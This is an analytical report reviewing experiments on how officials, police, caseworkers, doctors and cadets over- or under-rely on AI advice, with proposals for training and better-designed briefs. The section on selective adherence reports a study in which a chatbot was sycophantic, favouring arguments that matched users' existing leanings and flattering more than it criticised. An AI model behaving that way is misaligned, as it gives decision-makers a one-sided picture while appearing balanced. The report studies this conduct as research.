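How much a government would lose by banning AI advice depends on how its officials use it. Officials who accept nearly all of it add little to the system, so their decisions are only as good as the system is, while those who accept it only when it suits them will decide much as before, however good the system. Experiments with civil servants, police officers, caseworkers and thousands of people recruited online have found both habits.

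### Measuring reliance

In the standard design, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the right answer and controls when the advice is wrong.

When people answer with numbers, researchers can calculate how much weight they give to advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, saw numerical advice and forecast again. When two AI systems advised them at once, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. A participant who started at 90 and saw both systems recommend 120 would have ended near 110.

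This weight describes how far people move, but not whether they were right to move. To find that out, experimenters use questions with a right and a wrong answer and look at the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Two rates matter:

switching rate = wrong first answers corrected / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

holding rate = right first answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

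A low switching rate means under-reliance, and a low holding rate means over-reliance. Overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose two agency heads, Hart and Cole, each predict for 100 contracts whether the supplier will finish on time. Working alone, each predicts 60 correctly, while the AI system predicts 80 correctly.

| First answer | AI advice | Contracts | Hart right at the end | Cole right at the end |
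|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | 76 |

Both improve from 60 to 76, so a department that measured only accuracy would consider them equally good users of the system. But Hart gave up the right answer in eight of the ten cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, a holding rate of 20%. Cole has a higher holding rate, 80%, but a lower switching rate, 60% compared with Hart's 80%.

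The difference shows when the system gets worse. If an update leaves it judging only 50 contracts correctly, the four rows might hold 30, 20, 30 and 20 contracts. With the same habits, Cole would judge 66 contracts correctly and Hart 52, fewer than she got right without help.

Judging Hart by accuracy alone also gives her a bad incentive. She would have scored 80 by accepting all of the original system's advice, so a manager who looked only at her score would tell her to accept it without question. But someone who could always tell good advice from bad would have scored 90.

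In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, which means they accepted about three-fifths of the wrong advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides introduced more errors than they removed. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but did not make them better at recognising which advice to follow.

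### What the system fails to mention

Both rates cover errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research on aviation and monitoring tasks has found both kinds. Most experiments on advice measure only errors of commission. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the West Point military academy with the general public, counted a response as automation bias only if the person switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation.

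Measuring the effect of omissions in AI summaries requires a different experiment. A researcher could give two groups of officials the same submissions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and give only one group an AI summary that leaves the flaws out. If the group without the summary found six flaws and the group with it found three, the summary would have led officials to miss three more flaws. Nobody would have accepted or rejected any advice, so the rates of acceptance and rejection would not reflect this effect, even though omission is probably the more common failure in a ministry.

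The standard study design may also make participants look more careful than ministers would be, because participants must commit to an answer before they see the advice. A minister, by contrast, usually finds the recommendation in the first paragraph of a submission. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view.

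### Advice that fits what officials already think

In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, front-line officials most often said they combined the algorithm's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common practice, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are a weak way to detect deference, because few professionals will tell a researcher that they simply follow the algorithm, and some who defer will not have noticed that they do.

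Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found little special deference to algorithms in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype "selective adherence". It was as strong with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

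The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to such bias. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and civil servants may also differ from the general public for other reasons.

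These experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they would have found no automation bias even if participants had followed both far too readily. They therefore do not show that officials avoid over-relying on AI. A minister who already relies heavily on expert advice may trust a machine too much by treating it like an expert.

*Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, examined how Dutch police officers' own opinions affect whether they follow AI advice. The researchers gave 124 street-level officers an online survey in May 2021 with up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area and chose between two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one location. The researchers knew from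 interviews with officers which location most would consider sensible. For example, officers expect a gang that has robbed a cash machine to leave by the motorway in a fast car. The AI recommended the motorway location to some officers and the other location to the rest.

Officers trusted AI recommendations more when they agreed with the officers' professional judgement. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale for recommendations that agreed and 4.73 for those that did not. Adding a short explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

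Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to information that supports what one already believes. The officers' behaviour could also be reasonable. If an officer has learned from experience that robbers take the motorway, a recommendation that ignores the motorway is more likely to be wrong and deserves less trust. The scenarios had no true escape route, so the researchers could not calculate a holding rate or find out whether the officers' judgement would have beaten the AI's. Their practical warning holds under either interpretation. Officers who check AI against their own judgement will catch strange errors but miss the errors they share with it, and they will be hard to persuade when a correct recommendation surprises them.

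The same could happen in a cabinet. A finance minister who believes a tax cut will pay for itself may send a model's forecast of lost revenue back for more work, but put a forecast that agrees with her straight into the budget. Over a year, she would often follow the model but learn almost nothing from it.

An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) complicates this picture. It recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs, one before and one after an AI recommendation. Participants did not know how the recommendations were produced (the "DGP", or data-generating process). People who were nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them, but when it contradicted them they changed their beliefs a good deal, more than people with intermediate beliefs did.

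Under probability theory, the response to an adviser with a known record should be almost the opposite. Suppose an official is 99% sure of something, and a system that is right 80% of the time contradicts her. She should still be about 96% sure. If she had started at 50%, the same advice should have lowered her confidence to 20%. The confident participants therefore seem to have relied too much on the advice, though some extreme first answers may have been careless, and the advice may have made people look again.

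The police officers and these participants were doing different things, but neither group gained much from advice that agreed with them, because advice that confirms a firm opinion doesn't change the decision. Contrary advice can still sway people, at least when an experimenter shows it to them. In government, someone has to let that advice reach the official, and a chatbot doesn't relay it neutrally.

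*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot with 1,500 participants on 30 decision problems, including support for public policies, stock market forecasts and how to invest. Participants had an initial leaning, discussed the problem with the chatbot and then decided. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. In all 30 problems, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

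A sycophantic chatbot makes selective adherence harder to detect. The police officers saw a recommendation they disliked and gave it less credit, but a minister who consults such a chatbot may see fewer unwelcome arguments. She can then weigh everything in front of her fairly and still end up with a one-sided view. She would often agree with the AI, and a researcher who did not know her original opinion could mistake that for deference.

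### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial of language model advice in public services. Its 125 participants were caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for public benefits but do not decide the applications. Between May and July 2025, each took a test of 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance instead of using a live chatbot, had food stamp experts check them, and set the share of correct ones at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

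The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with chatbot suggestions averaged about 70%, and those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, reached 76%. They took 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for the control group.

Despite that large improvement, caseworkers followed the chatbot's advice too little in some cases and too much in others. Those with nearly perfect chatbots still scored about twenty points below what they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, even those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy substantially, especially on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. The table covers the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.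 The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of suggestions that must be correct for the gains from correct ones to equal the losses from wrong ones.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% right | 85% right | 30% right | 81% |
| Medium | 54% right | 79% right | 22% right | 56% |
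| Hard | 22% right | 68% right | 13% right | 17% |

People did so poorly on hard questions by themselves that a chatbot could be wrong most of the time and still help. On easy questions, it had to be right about 81% of the time just to avoid doing harm, though this figure is rough because only four questions were easy. The same logic should apply in ministries. An AI summary may help a transport minister in her first week but harm the judgment of an economist in her department who has studied bus subsidies for ten years.

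The real chatbot that inspired the trial, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a sample of questions that it had to answer in its own words, it got 76% right. If its errors were spread evenly across questions, its accuracy would be close to the break-even point on the easy ones and well above it on the rest.

Unlike in the standard design, the caseworkers answered each question only once, and the control group's answers stood in for their first answers. This avoids tying people to an opinion they have just stated, but it means the researchers could not identify which caseworkers gave up a right answer. On the easy questions, the fall from 75% to 30% implies that at least three in five of those who would have been right went along with the error.

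The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Each person seemed to have a general tendency to agree that depended little on the chatbot's answers.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search, found the same trade-off. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Raising or lowering officials' trust in AI would therefore mostly exchange one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, a department has to help officials tell right answers from wrong ones, for example with quotations from the rules that they can check. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest this, but they warn that it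 requires time and motivation, and 37% of their participants failed a question that tested whether they were paying attention.

Experiments that present AI advice automatically also don't show whether people would ask for it at work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes the trial together with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, but in the pilot, usage tended to decline. In the trial, the suggestion appeared next to the question, whereas at work a caseworker has to stop and ask for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also separates consulting the AI from following its advice. In rounds where participants had to take an extra step to consult their personal AI, only some did so. The switching and holding rates don't capture under-reliance by officials who never open the tool.

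### When disagreeing takes work

One reason people accept wrong advice is that rejecting it takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online crowdworkers in the United States, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to find and type in the right figure whenever they marked a statement incorrect.

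Participants who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment for this result. But this requirement also made people less likely to change figures that were right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

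The two kinds of mistake rarely do a government equal harm. An unnecessary query about a correct figure wastes an analyst's morning, but an uncorrected error in a budget may cost millions. Equal accuracy is therefore not very reassuring if the remaining errors are the expensive kind.

The layout of a ministerial submission similarly makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The minister can approve the recommended option with a tick and a signature, but rejecting it may mean writing a reason, sending the paper back and waiting for another. A department could reduce this difference by asking the minister for a sentence of reasons in either case. Beck and colleagues did not test this remedy, and ministers might copy the sentence from the brief.

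Some of their other results are as relevant to briefs as the effort effect. Participants caught 82% of the errors where the AI had misspelt or invented a figure, and about 77% of those where it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor three errors in a row at the start made a meaningful difference, though the early errors might have been expected to make people more careful.

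Attitude made more difference than any of these. Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same scepticism would have done more harm than good.

### Why the results differ

Some experiments find strong automation bias, some find little, and some find people rejecting good advice. The results depend partly on who took part and what they were asked to do. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the nine, five used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used experts on tasks outside their normal work. When experts did tasks from their normal work, the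 evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

The comparison rests on very few studies, and the review's groups add up to ten instead of nine. Experts doing their own jobs know the subject, care about the result and may have to answer for it, and we can't tell from these studies which of these protects them from following wrong advice. Experience is not always enough, because the caseworkers had an average of four years' experience and still followed wrong suggestions on questions that most of their colleagues could answer. But only 4% of them said they were very familiar with the material, so they may have known their job better than the subject of the questions.

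Ministers would be in a similar position on most days. A former barrister who becomes health minister is an expert in argument and in getting a bill through parliament but a beginner in epidemiology, and a reshuffle can make her a beginner in another subject within a year. The reassuring results for experts probably apply better to the analyst who writes the brief than to the minister who signs it.

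How much people rely on AI also depends on the kind of question. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, and Ziadeh and Knoche think people lean harder on AI because prediction is difficult. Most decisions that reach a minister involve many variables and are unclear, with evidence pointing in both directions, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that reliance increases under both conditions.

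Fluent text may add to the effect. A risk score of 7 out of 10 explains very little, so a reader is likely to question it. A language model gives reasons in good prose, and sounds equally confident whether the subject is fisheries or missile defence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that these explanations make the advice more credible, and that users who have no way of checking a particular field can't easily judge whether the advice is valid. The Dutch police, however, did not trust a recommendation significantly more when it came with a reason. Those reasons were only one or two sentences long and concerned something the officers knew well, so the result is weak evidence about how officials would respond to a six-page argument on an unfamiliar subject. A direct test would give one group of officials a forecast as a number and another group the same forecast as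 a well-written paragraph.

The stakes of a minister's decision are the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. A crowdworker who accepts a false emissions figure loses at most a small bonus, while a minister can lose her job. That risk should encourage her to check the figure, but it can also make her want a system's recommendation on file to defend her decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the conditions that change the size of automation bias. Its effect on a minister's behaviour depends on whether she expects to answer for the decision itself or only for having followed the procedure.

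### Hardly any senior officials

No participant in these experiments is known to have been a minister, head of government or department head. The closest are the 1,345 Dutch civil servants, followed by the police officers and caseworkers, who handle individual incidents and claims. The sixteen senior officials in the British intelligence exercise discussed AI outputs as a group, but nobody counted how often they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

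Research that did reach senior officials has mostly asked for their opinions. For ANU RegNet's *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies described the strengths and weaknesses they saw in generative AI between November 2024 and January 2025. In a European Commission (2026) study based on 31 interviews in eight public administrations, staff valued AI as an assistant but worried about over-reliance and losing skills. Such interviews show what officials fear, but they are a poor guide to how well officials use AI, given how bad the caseworkers were at judging the chatbot they used.

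Nobody can therefore quantify over-reliance on AI at the top of government, or even say with confidence whether it is higher or lower than among other people. It could be lower because senior officials have spent their careers listening to advisers who want something, and many hold firm views, which would make them hard to sway. But they also decide on subjects they have not studied, using papers that several people have already cleared, and may assume that any error would already have been caught. The Dutch studies and the work on sycophancy make selective adherence a reasonable first guess for politicians, because having strong opinions is part of their job.

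Researchers could test how officials respond to wrong AI advice instead of guessing or waiting for a crisis. They could ask officials forty short questions drawn from past decisions whose outcomes are known, show them AI advice that is deliberately wrong on some, and let them answer again. Suppose an official is right at first on ten of the questions with wrong advice and keeps her answer on eight. Her rate is 80%, but with only ten cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. One minister's score would therefore mean little, but newspapers would still report it, so the results would have to be anonymous. Forty officials with ten such cases each would provide 400 cases, which would narrow the range to about four percentage points on either side, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

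## Does knowing more about AI lead to better use of it?

A test of that kind could also show whether training works. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to understand AI before they base a major decision on it, while Green doubts that better-informed reviewers would catch many more mistakes. Experiments on other groups partly support both views. People who know a lot about AI may handle its advice somewhat better, but short courses have done little on their own. Practicing with a system that fails, or changing how people receive its advice, looks more promising.

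### Why a little knowledge may make things worse

Most experiments on automation bias have used small groups of Americans. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, instead surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Britain, the United States, China, Russia and South Korea. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and identified each as belonging to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and varied whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still undergoing tests.

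Each participant received a score from 0 to 1 for their background in AI. What they had heard or read about AI made up two-fifths of the score, and their experience with programming and AI applications another two-fifths. The remaining fifth came from two quiz questions, so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice.

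| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it, and those who know a lot can tell when to check it. The average participant scored close to the peak.

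However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were right to. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, regardless of what they told participants about its testing. Ignoring all of it would not have made participants less accurate on average, so the low rate of changes among the best-informed could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. More encouragingly, among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes after AI advice that were improvements rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70%.

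Few people had high scores, so the curve is uncertain at the high end. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, so a course might not move anyone along the curve. If it did, a short module like Australia's could make a wary official more confident without teaching her enough to notice mistakes.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, now with Laura Resnick Samotin, ran the same experiment on 236 West Point cadets, who are training to become army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets knew more about AI, and 14% answered both quiz questions correctly. They were also more guarded about it, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans. In the public sample, more people agreed than disagreed.

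The comparison of errors covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| AI background score, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
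| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to how well tested the source was. Across all rounds with advice, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

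In the study, algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and the cadets were no less prone to aversion. Aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

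The figure of about 45% seems too high, though. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, must have contained correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. If all 229 were real, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of these rounds, although they had answered 77% correctly during practice. The researchers defined following advice as switching to the recommended answer, so the count seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If the cadets were as accurate as during practice, only about 30 of the 229 were real rejections. The time limit probably made them less accurate, which would raise that number. Rejecting correct advice may therefore still have been more common than following wrong advice, which happened 20 times, but by a much smaller margin than the published rates suggest.

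The difference in automation bias is better supported, but the design can't show that training caused it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a little course credit. The participating cadets were American and mostly male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly female. Members of the public also answered earlier, in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft to begin with, and they may have tried harder because they expect to use such systems in combat.

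The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This complicates the case for AI literacy, because something about being a cadet mattered, and it apparently was not knowledge of AI. It might have been military training in general, or the kind of person who applies to West Point. Comparing new cadets with final-year ones would help separate these explanations, and randomly assigning some cadets to a course would do so better.

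Cadets are also much less senior than the people who make high-level decisions. They were about 23 years old on average, and their task was to identify aircraft by matching wing shapes against a guide. A general or defence minister has more experience, but decides what to do about an aircraft after other people have identified it, and usually has less chance to check the identification. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with mid- and late-career officers.

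### What instruction has achieved by itself

Older research on automation gives little reason to expect much from training. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They attributed much of the problem to limited attention. People check an automated system less when they are also doing other work, and knowing that they should check it doesn't free up the attention to do so. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) similarly write that training is a favoured response but does not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

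Chatbots differ enough from cockpit alarms to need their own trials, and the first results are mixed. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

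| | Accepted correct recommendations | Accepted wrong recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Longer text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Students who read the longer text rejected significantly more correct recommendations. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that difference was small enough to be chance. They seem to have become more suspicious of all the recommendations rather than better at spotting mistakes. They also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The trial had few students and only about four minutes of reading, so it is weak evidence about what a proper course would do. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance, though these used simulated AI systems rather than a chatbot.

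A much longer course did not prevent the problem among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because only half of the recommendations they saw contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

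NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of the doctors in each group did so. Their training lasted 20 hours, compared with 20 minutes for a government module. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, and they might have done even worse.

The opposite claim, that AI training greatly improves doctors' diagnoses, rests on a misdescribed trial. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (KAUST, 2026), the summary of a talk at a Saudi university, attributes a gain of 27.5 percentage points to an AI-literacy course. But according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), every doctor had at least ten hours of training, and the trial compared those who had access to ChatGPT with those who did not. The gain therefore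 shows what ChatGPT added for trained doctors, and the effect of the training remains unknown.

Knowledge of AI may also make people worse at judging their own work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately, as PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reported. This is a correlation, and confident people may learn more about AI. But a department that asks officials how well they use AI, as most of the surveys of civil servants did, could still get the most confident answers from those who judge themselves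 least accurately.

One likely reason instruction achieves so little is that it teaches general facts, while an official has to judge a particular output. A minister who knows that chatbots invent sources may trust all forty citations in an output a little less, but she still won't know which one is false.

### Practising with a system that fails

People who use a reliable system learn from experience to stop checking it. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they have saved effort, so they are more likely to skip the next one. A minister who has read 200 sound AI summaries would therefore be less likely to open the sources behind the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

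Training can interrupt this process by letting people see the system fail. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked its later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though still not completely. The participants who checked least were the ones who tended to act on false diagnoses. The experiment was small and predates chatbots, but it measured what people did after training instead of what they said they had learned.

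Dratsch and colleagues did the reverse, building trust with correct advice before introducing errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

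Subject experience therefore helped, but ten good suggestions were enough to mislead even experts in about half of the cases where the system failed. Experience can also lead people to ignore good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that more experienced participants relied less on AI, and warned that they might under-use accurate advice. Officials could do the same after seeing AI fail dramatically in a training session, because a single error can sharply reduce trust. An official who watches a chatbot invent a court ruling may refuse to use it even for sorting consultation replies, which it does well.

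A course would therefore also have to include the system's successes. For example, officials could work through twenty old submissions with AI summaries, where five of the summaries are flawed, and find out after each decision whether the summary was sound. They would learn what the errors look like in their own field and how often they occur.

The best recent evidence for practice with chatbots comes from a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. During the workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of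 the prompts left out important information.

The trained pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored modestly higher on the problems. Unlike the Estonian students, they did not become significantly more reluctant to use good material, accepting 74% of the complete prompts compared with 79%. Their answers to questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how well they did.

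Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable because they could not assign individual pupils at random. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasted beyond two days. Teenagers may also change their habits more readily than senior officials. The workshop did not teach pupils to detect sycophancy, check facts against other sources or decide when to avoid AI, all of which matter in a ministry.

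### Changing how the advice arrives

If attention is the main problem, it may be easier to change how officials make decisions than to change the officials. The best-known method, used in the experiments that Green cites, is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites further research supporting this. The method probably works because people who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's answer, and they notice when the two differ.

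People who form their own view before consulting AI can still benefit from its advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, according to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). A minister who wrote down her own view before opening an AI-assisted brief might likewise learn from it. On most subjects, though, the brief is the first thing she reads, so her own view would be little more than a guess, and an analyst who knows the subject is better placed to form a view before consulting AI.

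*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that explanations do not reduce over-reliance by themselves. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader can easily check a summary that links each claim to a paragraph in the source, but would have to redo the analysis to check three paragraphs on why a reduced bus subsidy is sensible.

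*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of warnings attached to individual recommendations. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each, but three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

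The warnings gave doctors information about the case in front of them, which general training can't provide. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors may have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT without judging any better themselves. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green. A ministry could use such a system to decide which claims an analyst should check first, but the analyst should still check the claims marked green.

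How carefully people check also depends on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Money alone may do less, since a small bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Officials are usually accountable for meeting a deadline or following a procedure, and neither rewards them for finding an error in a summary. A permanent secretary could change this by having someone recheck a random sample of AI-assisted briefs each month and discuss the errors with the people who cleared them.

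### What a trial for senior officials would measure

None of these experiments compared trained and untrained senior officials. A useful trial would assign officials to training at random, perhaps by letting half take the course now and half six months later. If officials volunteered instead, the keenest would probably enrol first, and the results would be as hard to interpret as the West Point comparison.

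The trial could also compare training with a better-designed brief. Half of each group, trained and untrained, would receive ordinary AI-assisted briefs. The other half would receive briefs that link to sources and note which claims a person had checked. If the new format helped everyone and training added nothing, departments could spend the training budget on analysts who check sources. If only trained officials used the links, departments would need both the training and the new format.

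The main outcomes should be how often officials correct their own wrong answers and how often they keep right ones, because a course that only made them suspicious would raise one rate and lower the other. Some briefs should leave out an important fact, to test for errors of omission. Researchers should also record what officials ask their staff, how long they take, and how confident they are in each answer. Satisfaction with the course and self-rated AI literacy would be poor substitutes for these measures, given the results from France and the law school test.

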